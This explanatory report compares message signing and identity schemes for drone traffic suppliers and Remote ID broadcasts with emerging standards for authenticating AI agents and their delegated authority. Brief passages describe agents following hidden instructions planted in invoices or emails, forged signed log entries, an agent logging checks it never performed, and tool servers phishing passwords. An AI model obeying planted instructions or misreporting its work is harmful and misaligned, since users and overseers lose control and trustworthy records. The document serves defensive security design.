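Access tokens would not settle the dispute described earlier, in which two drones collide and one supplier denies having received the other's flight plan. The suppliers' logs would not settle it either, because they are easy to fake. In the example from Rios and colleagues, the supplier that denies receiving the plan belongs to one of the operators in the collision, so it has a direct interest in the outcome.

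NASA's remedy is for each supplier to use a web standard to sign the messages it sends, including replies. Companies that run AI agents now use the same standard to sign their agents' requests to websites.

### Disputes that logs cannot settle

Two suppliers may agree that one sent the other a plan but disagree about what was in it. The discovery service stores only a rough outline of each flight's airspace, and many detailed plans would fit the same outline. After a collision, a supplier could produce a plan that it never sent but that still matches the discovery service's records.

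In another of NASA's scenarios, an operator may fly only if its pilots check a particular weather company's forecasts. A pilot takes off despite a forecast of dangerous gusts and loses contact with the drone, and the wind blows it into the roof of a house. The pilot then edits the downloaded forecast to show calm winds. The company's log shows that high winds were very likely, but the pilot can say that the company edited its log.

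In a third case, a drone smashes through an office window and injures people inside. The operator accepts that it filed a flight plan for that time but claims that its flight landed safely. It says the drone that hit the window was a different one and may have been stolen. A perfect record of the flight plan would not settle this dispute, because it would not show which drone hit the window.

### From the pilot's signature to the supplier's

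NASA's original supplier specification required both the remote pilot and the drone to sign each flight plan. The pilot's signature would prevent the pilot from later denying having taken part in the operation, and would expose any change made to the plan after the pilot had agreed to it. The drone's signature would show which aircraft the operator meant to use. The specification did not settle how the pilot and drone would sign.

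NASA's 2019 framework for authentication specified a method, JSON Web Signature, which is a common format for signing data that web services exchange. Messages between suppliers use HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages. Each message has a header, which holds details such as the date, and often a body, which holds content such as a flight plan. The sender signed the body and put the signature in the header. A signature in this format normally includes a copy of the signed data, but early tests with companies had shown that this could make the header too large, so NASA had the sender leave the copy out.

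Signing the message body worked only for some messages. A request for another supplier's flight plan, for example, may have no body to sign. A signature on the body also doesn't show where the sender meant the message to go. NASA had looked at an early draft of a general standard for signing HTTP messages but considered it too immature to use.

By 2022 NASA had changed its mind. In a shorter conference version of their memorandum, Rios and colleagues warn that a signing method designed only for drone traffic is easy to implement wrongly and would need its own extensive security analysis. They propose two IETF drafts instead. HTTP Message Signatures lets a sender sign chosen parts of any request or response, and Digest Fields adds a hash of the body, so the sender can sign that hash too.

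The proposal also changed who signs messages. The companies' servers would sign them, and the pilot and drone would not have to. Rios and colleagues describe protection against denials by every participant as a possible long-term goal, and suggest starting with messages between suppliers and between suppliers and operators. The dispute about the office window would therefore remain open, because a supplier's signature can prove which plan it shared but not which drone flew or who was flying it.

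### One signed plan and its receipt

HTTP Message Signatures leaves each industry to decide which parts of a message a signature must cover. A set of such decisions is called a profile, and Rios and colleagues drafted the NASA profile for drone traffic. If the survey supplier from the previous section changes its flight and sends the new plan to the delivery supplier, the two signatures might cover the following under that profile.

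| Part | Survey supplier's request | Delivery supplier's response |
|---|---|---|
| Method | POST (sends data) | POST, copied from the request |
| Target address | uss1.example.com/flights | Not required |
| Date | Tue, 01 Dec 2026 14:05:00 GMT | Tue, 01 Dec 2026 14:05:01 GMT |
| Content digest | Hash of the flight plan | None, as there is no body |
| Content length | 1,482 bytes | None |
| Status | Not allowed | 204 (success, nothing to return) |
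| Request's signature | Not allowed | Copied from the request |

The survey supplier writes these parts out in a fixed order and format. It adds the time of signing, an expiry time, the name of its key and the algorithm, and then signs the whole text:

request signature = Sign(survey supplier's private key, method + address + date + digest + length + settings)

The delivery supplier verifies the signature with the survey supplier's public key. It must also hash the plan it received and compare the result with the signed digest, because the signature covers only the digest. Otherwise, someone could replace the plan and the signature would still be valid.

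The delivery supplier then signs its response:

response signature = Sign(delivery supplier's private key, method + date + status + request signature + settings)

The request's signature ties the response to this particular plan. Without it, the delivery supplier could claim that its response acknowledged some other message. The survey supplier now has a receipt it could not have forged, because it does not have the delivery supplier's private key. If either company later produces a different version of the plan, the digest will not match.

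The receipt shows that the delivery supplier's server received the plan, but not that the server passed it on. Rios and colleagues describe a separate dispute in which an operator says its supplier never showed it the plan. Settling that dispute would also require signed messages between the operator and the supplier.

The order of the messages also matters, because nobody acknowledges a response. In the weather case, the forecast arrives in a response. The weather company's signature would expose the pilot's edited copy, but if the pilot claimed that the forecast never arrived, the company could prove only that the pilot's software had asked for it. The same would be true when one supplier requests a flight plan from another, as in the previous section.

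### When a signature is missing

Under the NASA profile, a supplier that receives a request with a missing or invalid signature must refuse it. It sends back a signed 403 ("forbidden") error with an explanation. A response is harder to refuse because the other supplier has already acted on the request, so a supplier that receives a badly signed response must instead report it to an oversight body within a set number of minutes. It must also report any response that does not match a request it made.

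Responses that report a server failure do not need a signature. A supplier could therefore avoid leaving a receipt by returning such an error or not replying. But the sender would know immediately that it had no receipt and could try again, whereas a dispute over text logs may begin only after a crash.

Suppliers would have to log every exchange with its signatures and keep the logs for a minimum number of days. The logs could be ordinary text files, because if anyone edited a message, its signature would no longer match. A supplier could delete a record, but the other party should have its own copy.

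The proposal was far from finished. It left the hash algorithm, key length, reporting deadline and storage period for others to choose, and it used the same placeholder for the deadline, in minutes, and the storage period, in days. It had no requirements for responding to security incidents, and it assumed that the industry already had a trusted system for issuing certificates. Even so, Rios and colleagues considered their unvalidated requirements a reasonable start.

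### What the field test found

The FAA tried signing messages in its 2022–2023 field test with six suppliers, using a method based on the same draft standard. Suppliers signed 99% of the messages that the test required them to sign, and fewer than 0.1% of the signed messages failed verification.

These figures show that several companies' systems could sign messages and read one another's signatures, but they are weaker evidence about security. The suppliers reported the figures themselves, and the FAA used data only from the later stages, after the suppliers had fixed most of the signing problems. The FAA also dropped two planned tests, one of how often suppliers accepted bad signatures and one for invalid tokens. The 1% of messages that were unsigned would still matter in a working system, because the NASA profile would require suppliers to refuse or report them.

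NASA added signing checks to InterUSS's automated tests for suppliers, although some users had trouble running them because the tests needed a different setup. The FAA considered the new method a significant improvement on earlier ones because it worked for every message in the ASTM standard. The FAA also said the requirements were written for research and would need another review before use in a working system.

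The signing method was still unsettled in December 2023. The FAA recommended JSON Web Signature, the format from NASA's 2019 design, in the main part of its slides for the industry, but described the newer HTTP draft in the backup slides. It said several demonstrations had shown JSON Web Signature to be relatively easy to implement. The FAA also recommended giving each supplier a separate certificate for signing and changing the discovery service to require and verify signed messages.

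Signing may not become a legal requirement. Rios and colleagues note that NIST's catalogue of security controls includes non-repudiation but applies it by default only to systems that need high security. The 2013 edition of ISO 27001 had no directly matching control, though its controls on evidence and records came close. Since the FAA has proposed accepting ISO 27001 as one way to meet its cybersecurity rules, a supplier might be able to comply without signing its messages.

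### The same standard in agents' web traffic

HTTP Message Signatures became a published standard, RFC 9421, in February 2024. Web Bot Auth is a profile of it for crawlers, AI agents and other automated visitors to websites. The current version, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), is a draft from engineers at Google and at Cloudflare, a company that protects and delivers traffic for many websites. An IETF working group adopted the draft, but it was not yet a finished standard when last updated on September 1, 2026. Its reference list includes no work on drones. The shared standard is a documented link between the two fields, but the comparisons that follow are inferences.

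Automated visitors have usually identified themselves to websites by a name in the request header, which anyone can copy, or by their network address, which a cloud company may rent to many customers. Web Bot Auth replaces these with a signature that a website can check without prior arrangement with the agent's operator.

The operator publishes its public keys in a directory on its web domain. The agent adds three lines to the header of each request. One gives the address of the operator's keys, another lists what the signature covers, and the last contains the signature. The website fetches the directory, finds the right key and verifies the signature. It can store the keys to check later requests more quickly.

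A signature of this kind proves less about the sender than a certificate from an authority that checks its members. As Meunier and Major explain, a valid signature shows that someone with a key published at a given address signed the request. It does not show that the operator is honest or that the request is authorized. Anyone with a domain, including a fraudster, can publish keys, and an operator with a bad reputation can start again at a new address.

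*Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can also use an authenticated agent's identity, so the signature does not show that a language model is taking part.

### What ChatGPT signs

OpenAI began signing requests from ChatGPT Agent on July 25, 2025, according to the bot-detection company DataDome. ChatGPT Agent uses a remote browser to carry out tasks for people. OpenAI now calls this browser ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser, though other companies still list it under the old name. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, a help page for website owners, lists Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel as companies that check these signatures automatically for their customers.

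Websites can also check the signatures themselves. The ticket seller SeatGeek does so to stop attackers from forging ChatGPT's requests, replaying them or changing them in transit. How well a signature prevents replays and changes depends on what it covers. The software developer Simon Willison published the header of a ChatGPT Agent request from August 4, 2025, which makes a comparison possible.

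| | NASA's 2022 proposal | Web Bot Auth minimum | ChatGPT Agent request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | Full address | Domain | Domain and path |
| Method | Covered | Optional | Covered |
| Body | Covered by a digest | Optional | No digest |
| Lifetime | Expiry required, no set limit | 24 hours or less recommended | 1 hour |
| Single-use number | Not required | Optional | Included |
| Response | Signed and tied to the request | No signature required | No signature required |

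A signature that meets only the Web Bot Auth minimum works for any request to the same website until it expires. Suppose an agent signs a request to read a shop's opening hours. Someone who obtained the signature could attach it to an order for a $4,800 camera, and it would still be valid. As with an API key, the attacker might find the signature in a log, even if the connection is encrypted. Meunier and Major warn about this and advise agents to sign more of each request.

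The signature on the ChatGPT Agent request could not be reused for a different page or HTTP method. A website could also reject a second copy of the request by storing its single-use number, but Web Bot Auth makes this optional. A site that did not store the number could accept the same request again for up to an hour.

The signature did not cover the request body. This does not matter when an agent only reads a page, but an order form usually sends the item, price and delivery address in the body. Meunier and Major chose not to require a digest (a hash of the body) because most automated requests have no body, and because agents would have to compute the hash before sending any data. If an agent sent an order without a digest, software between the agent and the shop could change the amount unnoticed, as it could with a plain API key.

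Web Bot Auth also doesn't require websites to sign their responses. Suppose a shop shows an agent a price of $480 and later says it was $4,800. The agent's operator would have only its own log as evidence, much as drone suppliers did before NASA's proposal. RFC 9421 could solve this problem too, since it allows signed responses. Web Bot Auth already recommends them for the directories that hold agents' keys.

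Meunier and Major do agree with NASA about shared keys. Web Bot Auth forbids message authentication codes, which MAVLink uses, partly because a shared secret breaks non-repudiation.

### Adoption by late 2026

The *2025 AI Agent Index* found that only one of 30 agent systems, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests (reported in Dalugoda, 2026, *HDP*).

More large companies started signing their agents' requests in 2026. Shopify announced in May that it was signing requests from its bots and agents, and Google started doing the same in June, according to the security company CHEQ. Meta began to sign some requests from its Muse agent around October 12 without announcing it. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that DataDome noticed the change, but that few of the agent's requests were signed by the end of the month.

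These announcements show which companies have started signing but don't show how much agent traffic is signed. On December 1, International Business Times' *Design Your Agent for the Messy, Human-First Web* (2026) described adoption of standards for an agent-ready web as "patchy at best". *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026), a study of what websites show to automated readers, still treats verifiable identity as an unsolved problem.

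Uneven adoption of signing limits how a website can treat unsigned requests. A drone supplier could refuse them once every supplier in the network had agreed to sign, but a website that did so would turn away most of its visitors, including people, whose browsers do not sign requests. Meunier and Major therefore leave the decision to each site and stress that a missing signature is not evidence of who sent the request.

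### Which agent is calling, not who instructed it

If a finance director asks ChatGPT to pay a $4,800 invoice through a supplier's billing portal, the portal can verify that the request came from ChatGPT, but it can't tell from the signature which OpenAI customer is paying or whether that customer asked for the payment. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists OpenAI as the operator and the access as "intermediary", meaning end users can control what the agent does.

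In a post from November 5, 2026, Cloudflare argued that websites bear the cost of disputed purchases and abuse because they see the agent but not the person behind it (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). Cloudflare has introduced a Hashed User ID, which lets a site act against one account without blocking everyone who uses the same agent. It also announced a coalition to develop standards for showing whom an agent works for, but did not name the members.

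OpenAI already separates the two questions for apps that connect to ChatGPT. Its developer guide *IP egress ranges* recommends certificates to prove that ChatGPT is calling and OAuth to identify the user. OAuth is also the standard behind the drone suppliers' access tokens.

Meunier and Major exclude user authentication, authorization and delegation from the scope of Web Bot Auth, and warn that a key tied to one person could let websites track that person. NASA's original plan to have each pilot sign was meant to identify individuals, because after a crash investigators need to know who was flying. A web user may have good reasons not to be identifiable at every site their agent visits.

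Adding more signatures does not solve the problem by itself. In an example from Meunier and Major, Alice's agent signs a request and sends it through a remote browser, which adds its own signature. The website can tell that the browser forwarded a request signed by the agent, but not whether the agent authorized the browser to act for it, let alone what Alice told the agent to do.

Web Bot Auth also protects messages in only one direction. It lets a website verify an agent's request, but does not help the agent verify the prompt, email or web page that led to the request. An agent that followed a hidden instruction in an invoice could still put a valid signature on the resulting payment request. Under NASA's proposal, each supplier signs what it sends and verifies what it receives, so it can reject a forged flight plan before planning around it. For an agent to verify its instructions in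 the same way, the instructions themselves would have to be signed, which a later section discusses.

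## Drone Remote ID and proof of who is reporting

The signatures described in the previous section identify companies that exchange messages over the internet. Someone who sees an unfamiliar drone overhead may have no internet connection and only a phone to receive the drone's broadcast. Under Remote ID, that broadcast gives the drone's identity and position, but US rules do not require proof of either.

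### What a drone must broadcast

Wiethuechter, Card and Moskowitz (2024), in *DRIP Entity Tag (DET) Authentication Formats and Protocols for Broadcast Remote Identification*, list three messages that every jurisdiction they know of requires drones to send at least once a second. One gives the drone's identifier, another its position, altitude, heading and speed, and the third details of the flight, including the operator's location. Drones send these messages over Bluetooth or Wi-Fi so that people can receive them on ordinary phones.

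None of the three contains a signature. ASTM's Remote ID standard, which defines the message formats, includes an authentication message but leaves the signing method largely undefined. The standard's own checking service needs an internet connection. Japan goes further than the United States by requiring drones to send an authentication message under a national scheme.

Without signatures, people who receive a Remote ID message can't tell whether it came from the drone it names, a different drone or a laptop on the ground. An attacker can also record genuine messages and replay them, with or without changes. If someone flies a drone over a prison while broadcasting the identifier of a delivery company's drone, guards who look up the identifier will find the delivery company. If the broadcast also gives a false location for the operator, the police may search the wrong street. Someone with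 a laptop and no drone could fill the guards' map with fake flights.

### An identifier made from a public key

The IETF's Drone Remote Identification Protocol, or DRIP, adds signatures to these broadcasts. Each drone has a private key and an identifier derived from the matching public key. *DRIP Entity Tag (DET) for Unmanned Aircraft System Remote ID (UAS RID)* (Moskowitz, Card and colleagues, 2023) defines the identifier as a 128-bit number in the format of an internet address, although networks do not use it to route traffic. One of its examples is 2001:30:280:1405:a3ad:1952:ad0:a69e, which has the following parts.

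| Part | Size | Value in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 28 bits | 2001003 (hexadecimal) | Marks the number as a DRIP identifier |
| Authority | 14 bits | 10 | Identifies the body that oversees the registry, such as the FAA |
| Registry | 14 bits | 20 | Identifies the registry that lists the drone |
| Algorithms | 8 bits | 5 | Specifies the signature and hash methods |
| Hash | 64 bits | a3ad19520ad0a69e (hexadecimal) | Ties the identifier to the public key |

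The authority and registry numbers are hard to spot in the written address because each is 14 bits long and a hexadecimal digit represents four bits, so the boundary between them falls inside a digit. In binary, the two numbers are 00000000001010 and 00000000010100. Joined and split into groups of four, they become 0000 0000 0010 1000 0000 0001 0100, or 0028014 in hexadecimal.

The hash covers the rest of the identifier as well as the key:

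hash = first 64 bits of cSHAKE128(prefix + authority + registry + algorithms + public key)

cSHAKE128 is a hash function that can produce a result of any length. The calculation also includes a fixed number that separates this use of the function from others. Anyone with the public key can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the identifier. If an attacker changed the registry number to make a drone look as if it belonged to a different registry, the hash would no longer match.

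A 64-bit hash is short enough to attack. An attacker could take over a particular identifier by generating new keys until one produced the same hash, which would take about 2^64 attempts. Moskowitz and colleagues consider this feasible, since a single Bitcoin-mining chip can compute about 2^62 hashes a day, although of a different kind. An attacker willing to take over any one of a company's 1,024 drone identifiers would need only about 2^54 attempts. DRIP therefore requires drones to register, and a registry must refuse a new key that produces an identifier it has already issued. An observer who checks the registration will then reject the attacker's key.

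### How the registry vouches for the key

Anyone can generate a key and compute a matching identifier, so the registry has to confirm that the drone is registered. It does this with an endorsement, a compact certificate of 136 bytes that includes this signature:

registry signature = Sign(registry's private key, start time + end time + drone's identifier + drone's public key + registry's identifier)

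The authority endorses the registry in the same way, and a top-level registry endorses the authority. In *DRIP Entity Tags (DETs) in the Domain Name System*, Wiethuechter and Reid set aside four authority numbers for each country and assume that traffic service suppliers will run the registries that list drones. The registries publish keys and endorsements in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses.

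An observer with an internet connection can look up a drone's key there. For offline observers, the drone broadcasts the whole chain of endorsements along with its own signed reports.

| Broadcast | Signer | Minimum frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement of the authority | Top-level registry | Every 5 minutes |
| Endorsement of the registry | Authority | Every 5 minutes |
| Endorsement of the drone | Registry | Every minute |
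| Current data, such as position | Drone | Every 5 seconds |

Suppose a park ranger sees a drone in a valley with no phone coverage. The ranger's phone already has the top-level registry's public key, which it uses to verify the endorsement of the authority below it. That endorsement contains the authority's key, which the phone uses to verify the endorsement of the drone's registry, and so on down to the drone. If the drone broadcasts at the minimum rates, collecting the whole chain could take five minutes. A phone that has already stored the key of the drone's registry needs only the drone's endorsement, which should arrive within a minute. But an offline phone can't check whether the registry has since withdrawn the drone's key, which a later section discusses.

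The endorsements alone don't show that the drone overhead is the registered one, because anyone can record and rebroadcast them. The drone has to prove it has the private key by signing something new. Its position is a good choice because it changes constantly, nobody can predict it exactly far in advance, and the ranger can check it by looking up. The drone also signs a start time and an expiry time, typically about two minutes apart, to limit how long a recorded report stays valid.

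Wiethuechter and colleagues suggest that receivers use colors to show the result. Green means the signatures are valid and the observer has checked the content, yellow means the receiver lacks a key or other data it needs, and red means a check has failed.

### Fitting a signature into a short broadcast

Drones that use Bluetooth must broadcast over its older version, Bluetooth 4, as well as Bluetooth 5. Bluetooth 4 has room for only 25 bytes of content in each transmission, and a DRIP signature takes 64. ASTM's standard therefore splits an authentication message into pages with 23 bytes of content each. A message can have up to 16 pages, but DRIP's signed data has to fit into nine, the most that Bluetooth 5 can carry at once. The first page also has 6 bytes of headers, which leaves:

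(23 − 6) + 8 × 23 = 201 bytes

The message type, the two times, the drone's identifier and its signature take up 89 of the 201 available bytes, leaving 112 for the data the drone is signing. DRIP defines four types of authentication message.

| Message | Signer | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Link | Registry or authority | An endorsement |
| Wrapper | Drone | Full copies of up to four ordinary messages |
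| Manifest | Drone | Hashes of up to 11 earlier messages |
| Frame | Drone | Reserved for future uses |

Phones that don't support DRIP can't read a Wrapper, so the drone also has to send the messages inside it in their ordinary form. Over Bluetooth 4, this means sending the same data twice. A Manifest avoids this by including only an 8-byte hash of each message. The phone hashes the messages it has received and compares the results with those in the Manifest, which works even if it missed some messages. Each Manifest also includes a hash of the previous Manifest and of the registry's endorsement, which links the reports to each other and to the registered key.

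A Manifest needs fewer transmissions than Wrappers, which matters on a crowded radio channel. In an example from Wiethuechter and colleagues, a drone sends eight ordinary messages and one endorsement every second, which takes 16 transmissions over Bluetooth 4. Signing the ordinary messages raises the total to 36 with Wrappers and 25 with a Manifest.

The broadcasts go only one way, so a phone can't have the drone resend a lost page. Over Bluetooth 4, the drone adds a page computed from all the others, which lets the phone reconstruct any single missing page. If two pages are missing, the phone usually can't use the message. Bluetooth 5 and Wi-Fi have their own error correction and send all the pages together.

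### Reports signed by the ground station

Some drones may also report their positions over the internet, so that traffic services can track them without a receiver nearby. ASTM's standard does not specify how the drone or its ground station sends these reports to the service. *Secure UAS Stateless Network RID* (Moskowitz, Card and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format for them.

Many drones have no internet connection, but their ground stations do. A ground station could forward reports that the drone has signed. It could instead write the reports itself from control-link data, such as MAVLink messages, and sign them with its own identifier. This would save radio capacity because the drone would send its status only once. The operator's phone could also pick up the drone's broadcasts and forward them.

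If the ground station forwards a report that the drone signed, the service can verify the drone's signature. If the ground station writes the report itself, its signature shows only that the ground station sent it, and the service has to rely on the ground station to have copied the drone's position correctly. If the control link does not use message signing, an attacker could feed the ground station a false position, which it would sign and send to the service.

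The service would send regular signed acknowledgments. If none arrived after four attempts to send the initial report, the flight would not start. Losing contact later could trigger a response such as an immediate landing, depending on the rules. The proposal was still incomplete in April 2026, and its security considerations section was blank.

### A genuine signature on a false position

Suppose a registered drone is filming a wildfire inside a no-fly zone, and its owner has changed the software to report a position two miles away. The drone signs the report with its own key, and a ranger's phone verifies both the signature and the registry's genuine endorsement. The signature proves that someone with the drone's key reported that position, but not that the drone was there. A faulty GPS receiver could also lead the drone to sign a false position, even if the owner is honest.

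Wiethuechter and colleagues acknowledge that DRIP can't establish whether a report is true. They require observers to compare the reports with another source of information at least once while tracking a drone, for example by looking at where it is. If the two differ by too much, the observer must reject the data as if the signature had failed. Ground receivers can make a similar check by calculating the drone's position from its radio signal. Without such a check, the sender might not be a drone, and Moskowitz and colleagues point out that a dog could be carrying the transmitter.

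Even a match is not conclusive, because someone on the ground with a registered key could watch an unregistered drone and sign accurate reports of its position.

The activity logs of AI agents raise the same question of truth, although this parallel is an inference. Suppose a payments agent claims in a signed log entry that it compared a $4,800 invoice with the purchase order and then paid it. The signature protects the entry from later changes, but it does not show that the agent did either. The company can confirm the payment from its bank's records, much as the ranger can confirm a drone's position by looking up. The comparison is harder to confirm, because the purchasing system's log might show that the agent opened the order, but not that it compared the amounts.

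Keeping the key in secure hardware does not solve this problem. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) warns that malicious software on an agent's computer may be able to use a protected key without extracting it. The software could then create false log entries that carry the agent's valid signature.

### A public identifier and a private name

DRIP lets the public verify a drone without learning who operates it. Public DNS records contain the drone's key and endorsements, and can point to a private registry that holds personal information. *DRIP Requirements* (Card, 2022) limits lookups in that registry to authorized parties.

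Suppose a resident sees a drone hovering over a neighbor's yard. The resident's phone can show that the drone is registered and that its reports carry valid signatures, but it does not show the operator's name. A police officer investigating a complaint could send the drone's identifier to the private registry, prove that the request is authorized and get the name. Wiethuechter and Reid leave registry policies to national authorities and do not specify how private registries should control access.

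This protects the operator's name but not the drone's movements. Anyone nearby can record the identifier along with the time and place, and the broadcast also includes the operator's location. If the same drone takes off from the same house every evening, a neighbor may be able to work out whose it is without the registry. In their 2023 specification, Moskowitz and colleagues say there is no expectation of privacy for these identifiers.

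A drone could use a new identifier for each flight to make tracking harder. By one estimate, a company with 30,000 delivery drones might need 11 million to 44 million identifiers a year, or one to four per drone per day. But people could still link the flights if the radio address of the drone or its ground station stayed the same. Drones with add-on Remote ID modules can't use this option in the US, because the rules require those modules to broadcast the drone's serial number.

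### Permanent and disposable identifiers for agents

Two 2026 proposals would create identifiers for AI agents. Both are early drafts submitted to the IETF, not adopted standards.

Duda, Korczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Certifying Identity and Capability-Based Delegation for Autonomous AI Agents*, derive an agent's identifier from its public key, as DRIP does for a drone:

identifier = algorithm code + base32(RIPEMD-160(SHA-256(public key)))

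RIPEMD-160 is another hash function, and base32 writes its 160-bit result as 32 letters and digits. The longer hash makes it impractical to search for another key with the same identifier. This formula omits the registry, which DRIP's includes. Instead, the agent's provider vouches for the agent and publishes the agent's key in DNS or in IPFS, a distributed file system. A service that has never dealt with the agent may still recognize the provider's domain name and trust the agent because of it. Duda and colleagues expect many agents to be short-lived and do not expect them to build long-term reputations of their own.

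Drake proposes a permanent identifier for each agent. A central registry generates a string of 20 random consonants, as in "id-qkckh-xxtcw-cxbvp-gpskg", and never assigns the same string to another agent. Because the identifier does not depend on a key, the agent can change its keys or hardware without losing its history.

The proposal has five levels of assurance. At the top two, each identity needs its own physical device, either a security chip in a computer or a token such as a smart card, with proof from the manufacturer that it is genuine. Someone who wanted 1,000 of these identities would need about 1,000 devices. This makes it expensive to replace an identity that has a bad reputation, which is cheap under Web Bot Auth. At the lowest level, the agent can use an ordinary software key, and new identities cost little.

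| | Drones under DRIP | Agents with key-based identifiers | Agents with permanent identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Hash of the key and registry details | Hash of the key | Random letters |
| After a change of key | New identifier | New identifier | Same identifier |
| Who vouches for it | Registry under an aviation authority | Agent's provider | Accredited registrar |
| What the public can see | Which registry lists the drone | Provider's domain name | Nothing about the operator from the identifier itself |

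The hardware requirement is only as reliable as the registrar that checks it. Drake acknowledges that a dishonest registrar could label software keys as hardware and that the central registry might not detect this. There is also little evidence yet of how the system would work at scale. The draft lists one registrar, which is in beta, and two services that accept its identities, and Drake runs all three.

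### What an agent's identifier reveals about its user

Even if a registry does not record a user's name, an agent's identifier can help other people learn about the user. Flanagan (2026) raises this objection in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, after an IETF meeting where several groups discussed agent identity. An agent's requests may reveal what the user is trying to do and under what constraints, which can be more sensitive than a list of the websites they visit. In one of Flanagan's examples, a person asks an agent to find an affordable flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out.

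No single company needs to know all of that. But if the airline, a clinic and a recruitment site all saw the same agent identifier, they could combine their records. Flanagan also questions whether services always need to identify an agent. A service may be able to confirm that an agent has permission to do something without learning who gave it.

Drake accepts that a permanent identifier is "a strong correlator" and could expose information about a user. The central registry would not hold operators' contact details, although a registrar might. Applications could also let an agent prove its assurance level without revealing its identifier. These measures would help with some requests, but a service could not recognize a returning agent without some lasting identifier. For someone who uses one personal agent for everything, that identifier could work much like a permanent identifier for the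 person.

The agent could use a different identifier with each service, as a drone could with each flight. But this would make it harder for services to warn one another about an agent that had caused harm. At Drake's top two levels, each extra identity would also require another device.

An identification system also needs rules about who may connect an identifier to a name. For drones, a national aviation authority can set these rules. Drake proposes a governance body to set policy and accredit registrars, but nobody has established it yet.

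## Standards for proving whom an AI agent acts for

An identifier can show which agent is making a request, but a calendar or payment service also needs to determine whose authority the agent has. The drone suppliers' access tokens, which are based on the OAuth 2.0 standard, identify only a company, but OAuth tokens can also identify both a person and the software acting for that person. Some engineers want to build agent identity on such tokens, while others argue that agents need new identity systems, in which people and agents sign their own grants of authority.

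### An agent as a running program

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft, treats an agent as a workload, the industry's term for a running piece of software such as a payroll job. Companies already have ways to identify workloads, and the draft reuses them instead of defining new protocols. Its six authors work for companies including OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and the identity providers Okta and Ping Identity.

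Under the draft, each agent has a unique identifier, such as spiffe://example.com/agents/scheduler. SPIFFE is a widely used standard for naming workloads and giving them credentials. Before an agent gets a credential, the company's identity system examines the program and the computer it runs on. It might check that the software matches an approved version. The system then issues a short-lived certificate or token, and it can repeat the checks at each renewal. The draft rejects permanent API keys.

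The language model must not have access to credentials. The software around the model holds them, and when the model's output calls for a new calendar entry, that software attaches the token and sends the request. An attacker who plants text in an email therefore can't get the model to reveal the token, although the model might still request something harmful.

An agent can also sign each request with its private key, for example by using a profile of HTTP Message Signatures from WIMSE, the IETF working group on workload identity. According to Kasselman and colleagues, the profile requires signatures to cover parts of the request such as the method and a digest of the body. This makes it closer to NASA's proposal for drone suppliers than to Web Bot Auth, which leaves the digest optional. However, signed responses are optional, and the signature protects the website's domain only if the agent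 includes it separately.

### Delegating access to a calendar

Suppose a finance director wants a scheduling agent to arrange a meeting with a supplier. The agent sends the director's browser to the company's authorization server. The director logs in there, ideally with a passkey, and sees that the agent is requesting permission to read the calendar and change events. If the director approves, the server sends the agent a short code through the browser.

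The agent then contacts the server directly to exchange the code for an access token, and must prove its own identity with its workload credential. The director has now approved the access, and the server has checked which agent is asking for it. The agent doesn't need to log in as the director and never sees the director's password.

The token lists the director as the subject and the agent as the client. The calendar service must use both when deciding whether to allow a request. It might let the director delete any event but not let an agent delete one with more than ten guests. It can also record that the scheduling agent made a change for the director, rather than that the director made it.

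Drone suppliers' tokens use the same standard, so a drone network could in principle issue tokens that identify the operator as well as the supplier, although this is an inference.

### When the agent calls a second agent

The supplier's office is across town, so the scheduling agent asks a trip-planning agent to work out when the director could travel. The trip planner needs to see the calendar. If the scheduling agent handed over its own token, the trip planner could delete meetings, and the calendar service would attribute the deletions to the scheduling agent. Only the calendar service should accept this token.

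The agents can instead use OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, a 2020 standard. The scheduling agent trades its token for one that works only at the trip planner. The trip planner then trades that for a token that works at the calendar. The three tokens might look like this.

| Field | Scheduling agent to calendar | Scheduling agent to trip planner | Trip planner to calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| sub (subject) | director | director | director |
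| client_id (client) | scheduler | scheduler | trip-planner |
| act (actor) | Not included | scheduler | trip-planner, and before it scheduler |
| aud (audience) | calendar.example.com | trips.example.com | calendar.example.com |
| scope | calendar.read calendar.write | trips.plan | calendar.read |
| exp (expiry) | 14:30 | 14:10 | 14:10 |

The director remains the subject throughout. The exchange standard defines an actor field, which identifies the agent acting now and can list the agents that acted before it. In this example the trip planner can read the calendar but can't change it, though the standard doesn't guarantee this limit. The authorization server's rules determine what each new token allows, so a badly configured server could give the trip planner as much access as the scheduling agent has.

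Under the standard, a service should base its decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor, and treat the list of earlier actors as information. The server signs the whole token and neither agent signs its own part, so an investigator reading the list must trust the server to have recorded the hand-offs correctly.

If the trip planner belonged to another company with its own authorization server, the scheduling agent would also have to get a signed grant from the director's server and present it to the other company's server, which would issue its own token. This works only if the second server trusts grants from the first.

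Kasselman and colleagues also recommend transaction tokens for use inside a service. A payment service may consist of several programs, and if they all pass the agent's access token along, a thief might find it in a log and use it to make a larger payment. The service can instead exchange the access token for a transaction token that covers only this payment of $4,800, which a thief couldn't use for a different amount.

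### What the two main agent protocols check

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, lets agents send tasks to one another. Both can carry tokens like the ones above, but neither requires a token that identifies a user.

Authorization is optional in MCP's November 2025 specification. When an agent reaches a tool over the web, the specification recommends a form of OAuth. A tool server that follows this recommendation must check that each token was meant for that server and must not pass the token to another service. When the tool runs on the user's computer, the agent gets its credentials from the computer's settings instead, and these may be just an API key. The deployer decides whether to require a login, what each permission allows, and when the agent must ask the user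 before using a tool.

MCP also lets a tool server ask the user for more information during a task. NIST warns that a server could ask for the user's password this way, which would let software impersonate the user. Under the protocol, servers should not use the feature to request sensitive information.

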